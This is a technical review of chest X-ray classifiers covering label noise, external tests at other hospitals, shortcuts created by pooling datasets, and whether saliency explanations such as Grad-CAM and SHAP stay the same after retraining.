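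Training on image-read labels gave an AUC almost 0.08 higher than training on labels extracted from reports, but the labels may not explain the whole gap. Wollek and colleagues state that the extracted labels had a sensitivity of 0.997 and a specificity of 0.991 against the image-based ones. At those rates, only about 34 of the 4,507 training labels would differ, and random errors in so few labels should barely lower the AUC. The confidence intervals, 0.918 to 0.949 and 0.832 to 0.882 respectively, reflect only the choice of test images, so differences between training runs could account for part of the gap. Several runs with each set of labels would show how much of it comes from the labels.

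A team that can reread only some of its images should start with the test set, because no training method can correct a misleading test. Rereading only the report-positive images would remove the false positives, but in Olatunji and colleagues' set it would miss the 53 cases of consolidation among the report-negative examinations. The team can instead read all the report-positive images and a random sample of the others, which takes less work than rereading everything, and then give each sampled case extra weight in the analysis.

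For training, the bounds suggest that one correct label is worth roughly two to five report-derived ones at the consolidation error rates. A hospital with a large archive can compare that ratio with its labelling costs, and may find that cheap report-derived labels are better value. If every report in a collection already has a label, reading the images is the main way to add information.

A single reader's labels still contain noise. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which experts disagreed with each other, or with their own earlier readings, in 5% to 40% of cases, depending on the specialty and dataset. When several radiologists read each test image, researchers can measure how much the readers disagree. This matters most for borderline cases, where the reports are also least reliable.

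## Tests at other hospitals: whether the classifier still works

With accurate labels and enough test cases, researchers can measure how well a classifier works on patients like those in the dataset. Another hospital has different patients, scanners and practices, so the result may not apply there. Researchers check this with an external test, which uses patients from a hospital that supplied no training data.

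In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first such tests on chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used the Indiana collection only for testing.

### How hospitals differ

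| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Average age | 47 | 63 | 50 |
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The differences can be even greater when a hospital treats kinds of patients missing from the training data. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, from Cincinnati Children's, describes a test of models trained to detect enlarged hearts on four public collections of adult X-rays. All of the models wrongly flagged healthy children, most often those under two.

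Equipment varies even within a hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department stored its images with black and white reversed. Labelling rules vary too. Zech and colleagues' program for labelling the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the NIH and Indiana labels.

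Different disease rates also change how often a flag is correct, even when sensitivity and specificity stay about the same. The network trained at NIH had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 21% at Mount Sinai, and 97% and 18% at Indiana. Its flags were correct 40% of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at Indiana.

Shortcuts can also fail at a new hospital. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital that took each X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 96% of the Indiana ones. The network did not need the token, because when they divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia classifier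 can use the same information, because a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays were positive for pneumonia, while only about one in eighty of the NIH X-rays were.

### Reading an external score

The table gives the AUC of each pneumonia network at each hospital.

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
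| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The Mount Sinai network's score fell by 0.085 when it was tested at NIH. Most of that drop probably reflects a harder test set or noisier labels, since the network trained at NIH reached only 0.750 on the same images. The NIH network's score fell by just 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but it was 0.107 lower than that of the network trained there. The size of a drop is therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier's performance suffers because it was trained at another hospital. Comparing the classifier with one trained at the new hospital is more informative, though many hospitals lack the data to train one.

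Neither single-hospital network did significantly worse at Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained. This is weak evidence that they transferred well, because Indiana had only 39 positive cases. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, 0.64 to 0.81 for the NIH network and 0.67 to 0.84 for the Mount Sinai one, so the comparison could have missed a substantial drop.

### How pooling creates a shortcut

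The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test set, far above its 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. In nearly three-quarters of the positive-negative pairs in that set, the positive came from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH. A network can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. The AUC from sorting patients by hospital alone is:

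AUC from source alone = (1 + P − N)/2

P is the share of positive cases from the hospital with the higher disease rate, and N is that hospital's share of the negative cases. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a model that ignored the images.

They then tested whether networks use this shortcut. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

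| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC from source alone | AUC, combined test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The networks trained on unequal rates scored higher on the combined test, but their advantage disappeared at Indiana. This is strong evidence for the shortcut because Zech and colleagues varied only the rates. The unequal rates may also have made the networks worse at Indiana, but this is less certain, again because there were only 39 positives.

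A team with a small collection has good reason to pool it with others, especially for a rare disease. Pooling is riskiest when one source supplies all the positive cases and another supplies all the negative ones, because a classifier can then achieve a perfect AUC by recognizing the source alone. A random split into training and test sets does not expose the problem, because disease and source coincide in both. Researchers can calculate the AUC for source alone before training and report the classifier's AUC within each source as well as for the pool.

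### COVID-19 and other pooled collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams combined new X-rays of COVID-19 patients with older X-rays of other people. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues found 2,212 papers on models for COVID-19 imaging and reviewed in detail the 61 that documented their methods well enough. They judged that none of the models had potential clinical use.

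In 16 of the 61 studies, the comparison group came from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five. A network could separate these children from adults with COVID-19 by recognising a child's chest. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Maguolo and a co-author removed the lungs from the images. A network could still identify which dataset an image came from, with AUCs of 0.92 to nearly 1, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

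Other teams used what Roberts and colleagues call Frankenstein datasets, which are assembled from existing datasets and released under a new name. The same image can then appear in two datasets that seem separate. One paper reported an external test on a dataset that contained both of the paper's training datasets. Only 12 of the 61 studies used a truly external test.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington looked for shortcuts in this kind of model. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, they built a network representative of those in dozens of studies and made small changes to it, because the same published instructions can produce different models. They audited hundreds of versions on thousands of X-rays, and performance dropped on new datasets. The Allen School (2021), the university's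 computer science school, reports that they concluded the models relied on shortcuts rather than signs of disease.

A large pool can have the same weakness. *Chest Disease Detection In X-Ray Images Using Deep Learning Classification Method* combined 57,111 images from three sources. One source supplied only tuberculosis images, 10,374 of the 13,711 in the pool. A classifier that recognised only that source would separate tuberculosis from the other classes with an AUC of about 0.88. The normal class also included many children. The paper's preferred network was 98% accurate on held-out images from the same pool, but its heatmaps sometimes highlighted the patient's arms or the edges of the image. The paper includes no external test and acknowledges that the classifier may not generalise.

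Careful selection of images can avoid at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, that property is a potential shortcut. The tests detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Two of the three contained images from several institutions, so combining sources does not necessarily create these shortcuts. The method can only detect shortcuts that researchers think to test for.

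### An audit of four public datasets

The four largest public chest X-ray collections each come from one hospital or health system. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each collection and tested every network on all four. They used only back-to-front X-rays, to remove one known difference between hospitals. They used six categories: pneumonia, pneumothorax, enlarged heart, pleural effusion, lung cancer and no finding. The table shows the AUC averaged over the six categories and the seven designs.

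| Trained on | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test | ChestX-ray14 test | PadChest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Even the smallest of these datasets had 14,180 images after filtering, several times as many as Indiana, so training on many cases from one source did not prevent the drop. Some results are suspiciously bad, though. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR did little better than guessing on CheXpert, although both collections come from US hospitals, the same program labelled both, and an effusion looks much the same in either. Differences in how the datasets' creators processed the image files may partly explain this.

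Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the choice of datasets mattered more than the choice of network. No design was consistently best, but the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.86 among networks that were all trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest. The team trained each network only once, so a good result could reflect luck rather than a better design. The PadChest results also depend on very few cases of pneumothorax. The filtered dataset contained 48, so a test set made from a tenth of it would have about five.

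They also trained a network to identify which dataset an image came from. It recognised 90% of the CheXpert images and at least 99.9% of those from each other dataset. A shortcut was therefore available to the disease classifiers, as Zech and colleagues found at their hospitals, but the test did not measure how much the classifiers relied on it.

Performance also varied between groups of patients within a dataset. The next table gives AUCs for one design, DenseNet-161, trained and tested on the same dataset. The brackets show each group's share of the dataset. MIMIC-CXR had no information on age or sex.

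| Patients | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 (34%) | 0.90 (45%) | 0.91 (53%) |
| Men | 0.85 (66%) | 0.93 (55%) | 0.96 (47%) |
| Under 40 | 0.60 (19%) | 0.85 (32%) | 0.68 (6%) |
| 40 to 64 | 0.88 (49%) | 0.94 (56%) | 0.97 (31%) |
| 65 and over | 0.75 (32%) | 0.61 (12%) | 0.82 (63%) |

Rafferty and Rajan link the lower scores to groups with fewer training cases. That fits the under-40s but not the older PadChest patients, who made up most of the dataset and still had a much lower AUC than those aged 40 to 64. Women, also a slight majority in PadChest, had a lower AUC than men. The number of cases is evidently only part of the explanation. A hospital with a different mix of ages could get a different score even if it used the same scanners.

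Two radiologists then checked the labels of 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images per category in each dataset. Each radiologist agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels in each dataset. Agreement was lowest for lung cancer, pneumonia and pneumothorax, at 45% or less for each. Some of the disagreement over lung cancer may have arisen because the audit had renamed the datasets' broader "lung lesion" label as "lung cancer". The sample gave rare and common categories equal weight, so the figures are not error rates for the whole datasets.

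At least one radiologist disagreed with the label for 70 of the CheXpert images, and in 64 of those cases the original report supported the radiologist. Most of these errors therefore came from the software that read the reports, whereas Olatunji and colleagues mainly blamed findings that radiologists had left out of their reports. Because so many labels were wrong, the AUCs in the audit are only a rough guide to how well the networks detected disease at any of the hospitals.

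### Counting hospitals as well as cases

Adding more images from the same hospital does little to show how a classifier performs at hospitals in general. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

Effective number of cases = n/(1 + (m − 1)ICC)

Here n is the total number of images and m is the number from each hospital. ICC, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between hospitals. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of images correctly on average. Since each result is either right or wrong, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With an ICC of 0.01, the variance between hospitals is 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.04, so a typical hospital's accuracy is about four percentage points from the average.

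The formula comes from the variance of an average. If all n results were independent, the variance would be 0.16/n. But each result is slightly correlated with the m − 1 others from its hospital, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ICC. For 4,000 images from two hospitals, m is 2,000 and the multiplier is 1 + 1,999 × 0.01, or about 21. The 4,000 images therefore estimate average performance across hospitals about as precisely as 190 independent cases would.

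| Hospitals | Images per hospital | Total images | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 190 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 200 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 1,340 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 3,360 |

Taking the 4,000 images from 20 hospitals instead of two increases the effective sample size about sevenfold, while collecting a hundred times as many images from the same two hospitals barely increases it.

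The formula assumes that the hospitals are a random sample of those where the classifier might be used, that each supplies the same number of images, and that results from different hospitals are independent. It applies to averages such as accuracy, while the AUC needs a different calculation. The ICC of 0.01 is also an assumption, and two hospitals are too few to estimate it. At an ICC of 0.05, the same 4,000 images would give only about as much information as 40 independent cases. A team that only wants to know how the classifier performs at those two hospitals doesn't need this adjustment and can count all 4,000 images.

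### Good transfers and bad thresholds

Some classifiers do well at other hospitals. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* reports an AUC of 0.995 for separating pneumonia from normal X-rays and 0.984 in a second group of patients. In Rafferty and Rajan's audit, one network trained on CheXpert scored 0.82 on CheXpert and 0.88 on PadChest. An external score can be higher than the internal one if the new hospital's cases are easier or its labels are cleaner.

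In other cases the classifier still ranks images well, but its threshold no longer works. One of Rafferty and Rajan's networks, a ResNet-50 trained on ChestX-ray14, had an AUC of 0.91 on that dataset and 0.88 on PadChest. At the thresholds they had chosen on ChestX-ray14, its average sensitivity rose from 81% to 98%, but its specificity fell from 76% to 18%. The network generally gave the PadChest images higher scores, so it flagged most of the healthy patients.

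A hospital can fix this kind of failure by choosing a new threshold based on its own patients. If the scores of patients with and without a finding follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 0.88 can reach about 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Rafferty and Rajan kept the old thresholds because they think hospitals can rarely adjust them in practice. If 1% of examinations are positive, a hospital would have to label about 2,000 to find even 20 positive cases.

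Changing the threshold cannot improve how well a classifier ranks images with disease above those without it. Zech and colleagues set a new threshold for each test set so that the network would catch about 95% of the pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, the network trained at Mount Sinai had a specificity of 43% on Mount Sinai's own test set, 18% on NIH's and 9% on Indiana's.

### What an external test leaves open

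When a classifier performs worse at another hospital, the external test does not show why. NIH and Mount Sinai differed in patient age, scanners, labelling rules and pneumonia rates. Researchers can separate these causes only by changing one at a time, for example by having the same radiologists label both test sets or by comparing patients of similar age and severity.

Performance can also drop without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two datasets from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the dataset the training cases came from and 0.67 on the other, which extended almost a year further into the pandemic. If the second dataset had come from another hospital, the researchers might easily have attributed the drop to the change of hospital.

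A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score well even at other hospitals, because hospitals often share practices. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so the tube appears in many positive X-rays. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might score well at every hospital that treats the condition this way and still miss the condition in new emergency patients, who do not have a tube yet. Researchers would have to score untreated patients separately to detect this.

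## Retraining experiments: whether explanations stay the same

A researcher who suspects that a pneumothorax classifier has learned to detect chest tubes can use a saliency map to see which part of the X-ray the classifier responds to. But the map describes only one trained network, and another with the same AUC may have a different map. Retraining experiments measure how much the maps change when a team trains the network again, on the same X-rays or on others from the same hospital. The result matters most for claims about networks in general, such as that they recognise an enlarged heart by its outline.

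### How Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP work

Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer. This layer has many channels, each of which is a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned visual pattern appears at each position. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of channel k at position (i, j), and let y be the network's score for the finding. Grad-CAM calculates how much y would change if each value rose slightly, then averages the answers over the Z positions in the grid to get a weight for the channel:

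wₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets any negative total to zero:

Map(i, j) = max(0, Σ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose one channel has the value 1 along the edge of a collapsed lung and another has it along a chest tube. With weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the map is brightest on the lung edge, and swapping the weights makes it brightest on the tube. Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, as Cedro and Chlebus (2026) explain in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. For an X-ray 224 pixels wide, common networks have a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers about 2% of the image.

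LIME needs only the network's output. It divides the X-ray into patches, makes many copies with randomly chosen patches blanked out, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient is its importance. If each copy hides about half the patches, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly 2s/√N, where N is the number of copies and s is the typical error of the linear formula. If s is 0.1, the standard error is about 0.02 for 100 copies and 0.002 for 10,000.

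SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who cooperated to earn it. Here the players are features, such as patches of an image or entries in a medical record. Dineen, Kridel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, give the formula for feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

F is the set of all features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S. The sum covers every S. Suppose a network gives a pneumothorax probability of 0.1 with the lung edge and the tube hidden, 0.5 with only the edge visible, 0.6 with only the tube visible and 0.9 with both visible. The edge adds 0.4 if it appears first and 0.3 if it appears second, so its value is the average, 0.35. The tube's value is 0.45 by the same calculation,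 and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.8.

An image with 49 patches would require about 280 trillion sets for each patch, so practical versions of SHAP use approximations. They also replace hidden features, usually with values from a background sample of training cases.

### Where the variation comes from

An explanation can change because researchers drew different training cases, because they used a different random seed, or because the explanation method makes random choices. They can separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed. To measure the effect of the seed, for example, they retrain on the same cases with different seeds and explain the same test images. Grad-CAM makes no random choices, so any difference between two of its maps for the same X-ray comes from the networks. With LIME or SHAP, researchers first have to run the method several times on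 one network to see how much its explanations vary when the network stays the same.

Some papers use "explanation stability" for something else. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* measures whether maps from one network stay the same when the image becomes brighter, blurrier or more compressed. A network can do well on this test even if retraining it would produce entirely different maps.

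### Why predictions can agree when explanations do not

A linear model with two features shows how this happens. Suppose radiologists have given each X-ray a numerical score for pneumothorax, and a researcher predicts the score from a disease sign (the visible edge of a collapsed lung) and a medical device (a chest tube):

Score = w₁ × lung edge + w₂ × chest tube + error

Each feature is +1 when present and −1 when absent, each appears in half of the X-rays, and the error has a standard deviation of 1. With n cases and a correlation of r between the features, the standard error of each weight is:

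SE = 1/√(n(1 − r²))

For 100 cases, this is 0.10 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.23 if their correlation is 0.9, which is 2.3 times larger.

A correlation of 0.9 means the edge and the tube are both present or both absent in 95 of the 100 X-rays. Those 95 X-rays provide information only about the sum of the two features' weights. Information about the difference comes from the other 5, which have one feature without the other. The standard error is therefore 1/√95, or 0.10, for the sum and 1/√5, or 0.45, for the difference.

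If both true weights are 0.3, one sample could easily give weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and another 0.1 and 0.5. The two models would give opposite explanations of pneumothorax, but both would give a patient with a collapsed lung and a tube a score of 0.6. A patient with a collapsed lung and no tube would score 0.4 with the first model and −0.4 with the second. Few such patients would appear in a test set from the same hospital, so this difference would barely affect the AUC.

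Collecting more cases helps, but slowly. Suppose the true weights are 0.4 for the lung edge and 0.2 for the tube. A study would need about 390 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that the edge matters more if the features are uncorrelated, and about 3,900 if their correlation is 0.9. The larger number is roughly the size of the whole Indiana collection, and this model has only two features, while a neural network has millions of parameters.

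The random seed affects which feature a model relies on more when the training data cannot separate the features' effects. If the edge and the tube always appear together, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. A model whose edge and tube weights start at random values of 0.2 and −0.2 ends at 0.5 and 0.1, while one that starts at −0.2 and 0.2 ends at 0.1 and 0.5, and both fit the training data equally well.

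With some simpler models, the random seed does not change the explanation. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) compares a large language model with a logistic regression whose training always converges to the same solution. A team can likewise remove the effect of the seed by freezing a pretrained encoder and training only a final layer of this kind. The explanation can still change with the training sample or the choice of encoder.

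### Retraining chest X-ray networks

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained a network on a subset of 77,483 MIMIC-CXR X-rays labeled for pulmonary edema, changing only the random seed or the order of the training images. Average accuracy was 75% to 76% in both sets of runs. They then explained the predictions with SHAP and with integrated gradients, which adds up each pixel's effect as a blank image gradually turns into the real one.

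To compare two networks, Watson and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell which network an explanation came from. If its accuracy is M, then:

Consistency = 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|

Consistency is 100% when a classifier can only guess which network is the right one, and 0% when it is always right. Watson and colleagues report an average of about 33%, which corresponds to identifying the right network about five times in six.

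This is good evidence that the explanations differed, but it does not show how much. Two sets of maps could highlight the same part of the lung and still differ in a faint, regular pattern that the classifier detects. Watson and colleagues also measured the classifier's accuracy on the same explanations they trained it on, so overfitting could make the networks look less consistent than they were. They contrast the 33% with 94% for support vector machines, an older kind of model, but they trained those only on handwritten digits, so the result does not show that support vector machines would give stable explanations of X-rays.

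Part of the variation in explanations may come from the predictions themselves. Zech, Forde and Littman (*Individual predictions matter*, 2019) trained CheXNet, a chest X-ray network, 50 times with different seeds. The seed changed only the order of the training images, because every run started from the same pretrained weights. For a typical X-ray, the highest predicted probability of a finding was still about 12 times the lowest, and the AUC on a large test set did not fully reflect this variation. Averaging ten networks cut the relative spread of the predictions from 54% to 17%, about the same reduction as averaging ten independent measurements.

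Averaging can also help with explanations. If several networks use the same background sample, the SHAP values for their average output are the averages of their individual SHAP values. Watson and colleagues found that combined models still had inconsistent explanations, but their combined X-ray model used only three networks.

### How similar the maps look

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared the maps directly in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. They used 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia, and tested eight saliency methods, including Grad-CAM. For each finding, they trained two InceptionV3 networks and one DenseNet-121, which has a different design.

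Arun and colleagues scored each pair of maps with the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and 0 means they have no structural similarity. They set a low baseline of 0.5, the midpoint of this scale. For a high baseline, they separately trained pairs of networks to mark the abnormality directly and compared their outputs.

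| Comparison | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, most similar method (XRAI) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Same design, least similar method (SmoothGrad) | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Different designs, most similar method (XRAI) | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Different designs, least similar method | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Networks trained to mark the abnormality | 0.98 | 0.80 |

For pneumothorax, only XRAI and a variant of Grad-CAM exceeded 0.5 when the two networks had the same design, and no method did when the designs differed. Grad-CAM fell below 0.5 for pneumothorax but exceeded it for pneumonia. Grad-CAM did better in an earlier short paper by the same team, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which used only the pneumonia data and compared how the maps ranked the pixels. In that comparison, Grad-CAM's maps were the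 most similar across designs. Whether a method appears stable may therefore depend on the medical finding and the measure of similarity.

XRAI's high scores are less impressive than they look. Arun and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Even with every layer randomised, XRAI's maps resembled the originals more than maps of two different X-rays resembled each other. A method that ignored the network and outlined the ribs would give identical maps after every retraining. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test on both datasets, so its maps at least depend on what the network has learned.

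The 0.5 baseline is a midpoint with no special meaning for a doctor comparing two maps. The 0.98 baseline for pneumothorax comes from networks that leave most of the image blank, and two mostly blank images are similar almost everywhere. The study also compared only one pair of InceptionV3 networks for each finding, so it didn't measure how much the similarity varies between pairs. Even so, the low scores for several methods are a strong reason not to draw conclusions from one network's map. The saliency maps in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* also differed visibly between training runs.

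### Why some findings may have more stable explanations

Experiments on text suggest one reason for differences between findings. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained language models with 200 seeds per task and kept those with nearly equal accuracy. In one task, sentences in one class contained "John" and those in the other contained "James." The models were always right, and their explanations almost always highlighted the name. When a random word replaced "James," the models were still always right, but the explanations for that class became much less stable. Its sentences now differed from the others only in lacking "John," and an explanation cannot highlight a missing word.

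For that class, the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the others was about 0.7. This overstates how well any two models agree, because averaging removes much of the variation between models. If every pair of models is equally similar, the correlation between two models is only about 0.5.

A normal chest X-ray is similar, because it is defined by the absence of abnormalities. Maps that explain why a network classified an X-ray as normal may therefore be less stable than maps for an obvious effusion, though Loncour and colleagues did not test images.

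### Larger networks do not reliably give better explanations

Cedro and Chlebus tested whether a larger network would learn the right features. They trained 11 models of 7 million to 303 million parameters with three seeds on each of three datasets, one of pet photographs and two of chest X-rays, for a total of 99 runs. They explained the results with five methods, including Grad-CAM and a variant of SHAP.

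They measured what share of the most important pixels fell inside the area that people had marked. If the marked area contains 700 pixels, the score is the share of the map's 700 highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it. A random map's score would be about equal to the share of the image that is marked. The table leaves out one pretrained network on the COVID-19 and pet datasets because it did not finish learning on them in the time allowed.

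| Dataset | Images | AUC | Share of image marked | Grad-CAM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 4,369 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 18% | 20% to 32% |
| Pets | 7,390 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 30% | 31% to 46% |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 12,047 | 0.77 to 0.87 | 1.4% | 1% to 2% |

For pneumothorax, networks with an AUC of up to 0.87 produced maps that located the marked area about as well as chance. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the marked areas, but also that small location errors count heavily when the target is so small. The Grad-CAM result is especially hard to interpret because one cell of its 7-by-7 grid is larger than the average marked pneumothorax.

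Model size made little difference. In 90 comparisons, the largest model was significantly better in 11, while smaller ones significantly matched or beat it in 31. The other 48 showed no significant difference, and most of the differences found were small. Pretraining did not consistently improve the explanations either. Explanations from pretrained models were better in 15 of 60 comparisons and equal or worse in another 15.

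These results don't show how many cases a team needs. Cedro and Chlebus varied the size of the models but always trained them on the full training set, and the three datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of dataset size. The study also cannot show that maps stay the same after retraining. Average scores varied little between seeds, but two networks could both average 25% while highlighting different areas on every X-ray.

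### Whether more training cases would help

The most direct evidence on sample size comes from text classification. In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, Buckmann and Hill (2024) trained classifiers to judge whether financial news was positive, negative or neutral. They passed each sentence through a pretrained language model, reduced the output to ten numbers and trained a logistic regression on those. To explain a prediction, they deleted each word in turn and measured how far the sentence moved relative to the boundary between two classes.

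They used the average explanation from models trained on 200 sentences as a reference, and split the error of a model trained on a smaller sample into two parts:

Error = (this model's explanation − average for samples of this size) + (average for samples of this size − reference)

The first part is the spread between training samples, and the second is a consistent shift caused by having fewer cases. With 30 training sentences, the shift was only about a third as large as the spread. Small samples therefore gave roughly the right explanation on average, though explanations from individual models varied around it. Buckmann and Hill considered even this spread acceptable for the important words.

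A hospital has only one training sample, so it cannot observe this scatter directly, but it can estimate the scatter by bootstrapping its training cases and retraining on each resampled set. The encouraging result for text may not carry over to X-ray networks, because Buckmann and Hill's final classifier had very few adjustable values, which made it much more stable than a network with millions.

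Dineen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 to 32,000 rows of census data and checked whether SHAP agreed with another measure of each feature's importance. The similarity was 0.70 with 1,000 rows, fell to 0.49 with 4,000 and rose to 0.87 with 32,000. They concluded that they had too little evidence to say that more data makes the explanations more alike. Because the experiment compared two explanation methods, it does not directly test whether explanations stay the same after retraining.

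Larger background samples reduce the random variation in SHAP values. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, trained one network to predict deaths in intensive care and never retrained it. They drew 100 background samples of each size and recalculated the SHAP values each time. When the samples grew from 100 to 1,000 patients, the variance of the values for age fell by 93%. The exact order of the variables still changed from sample to sample, especially in the middle of the ranking. A team with enough computing power can reduce this variation without collecting new cases by using its whole training set as the background.

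Medical imaging has very little evidence on whether explanations stay the same after retraining, and no study seems to have varied the number of training cases and measured how stable the explanations were. *Efficient Deep Network Architectures for Fast Chest X-Ray Tuberculosis Screening and Visualization* describes a network trained on about 660 patients from combined datasets, whose map for one patient looked clearer than the map from a network trained on a single dataset. This comparison was made by eye for one patient, and it does not show whether a second network trained on 660 patients would give the same map. *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets* trained 39 network designs on seven fractions of four medical image datasets, with five repetitions, but measured only performance.

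Researchers could run such a study on any large collection. For each training set size, they could draw ten sets of patients, train five networks on each, and record a summary of each network's map, such as the share of importance that falls on the heart. The variance among networks trained on the same patients measures the effect of the seed. The variance among the averages of the ten patient sets also includes a fifth of this seed variance, so subtracting that fifth leaves the effect of the sample. If the seed variance were 0.04 and the variance among averages 0.03, the sample variance would be 0.022.

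### Written explanations learned from reports

Some systems explain a classifier's output in words. Training them requires examples of written explanations, and radiology reports are the obvious source. MIMIC-NLE contains 38,003 image-explanation pairs, with explanations that software extracted from the MIMIC-CXR reports. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, point out that a system trained to copy such explanations learns how radiologists justify a diagnosis. Its explanations may sound right but have little to do with how the classifier reached its answer.

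Explanations taken from radiology reports also keep the reports' writing habits. One MIMIC-NLE explanation reads "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema," which hedges the diagnosis and gives no evidence for it. Another begins "There is again a coarse reticular abnormality," which refers to an earlier scan that the classifier never receives. In about 15% of the explanations, the labelling software found no evidence for the diagnosis. About 77% mention lung opacity, a vague term for a pale area, so a system could often match the radiologist's evidence by mentioning opacity every time.

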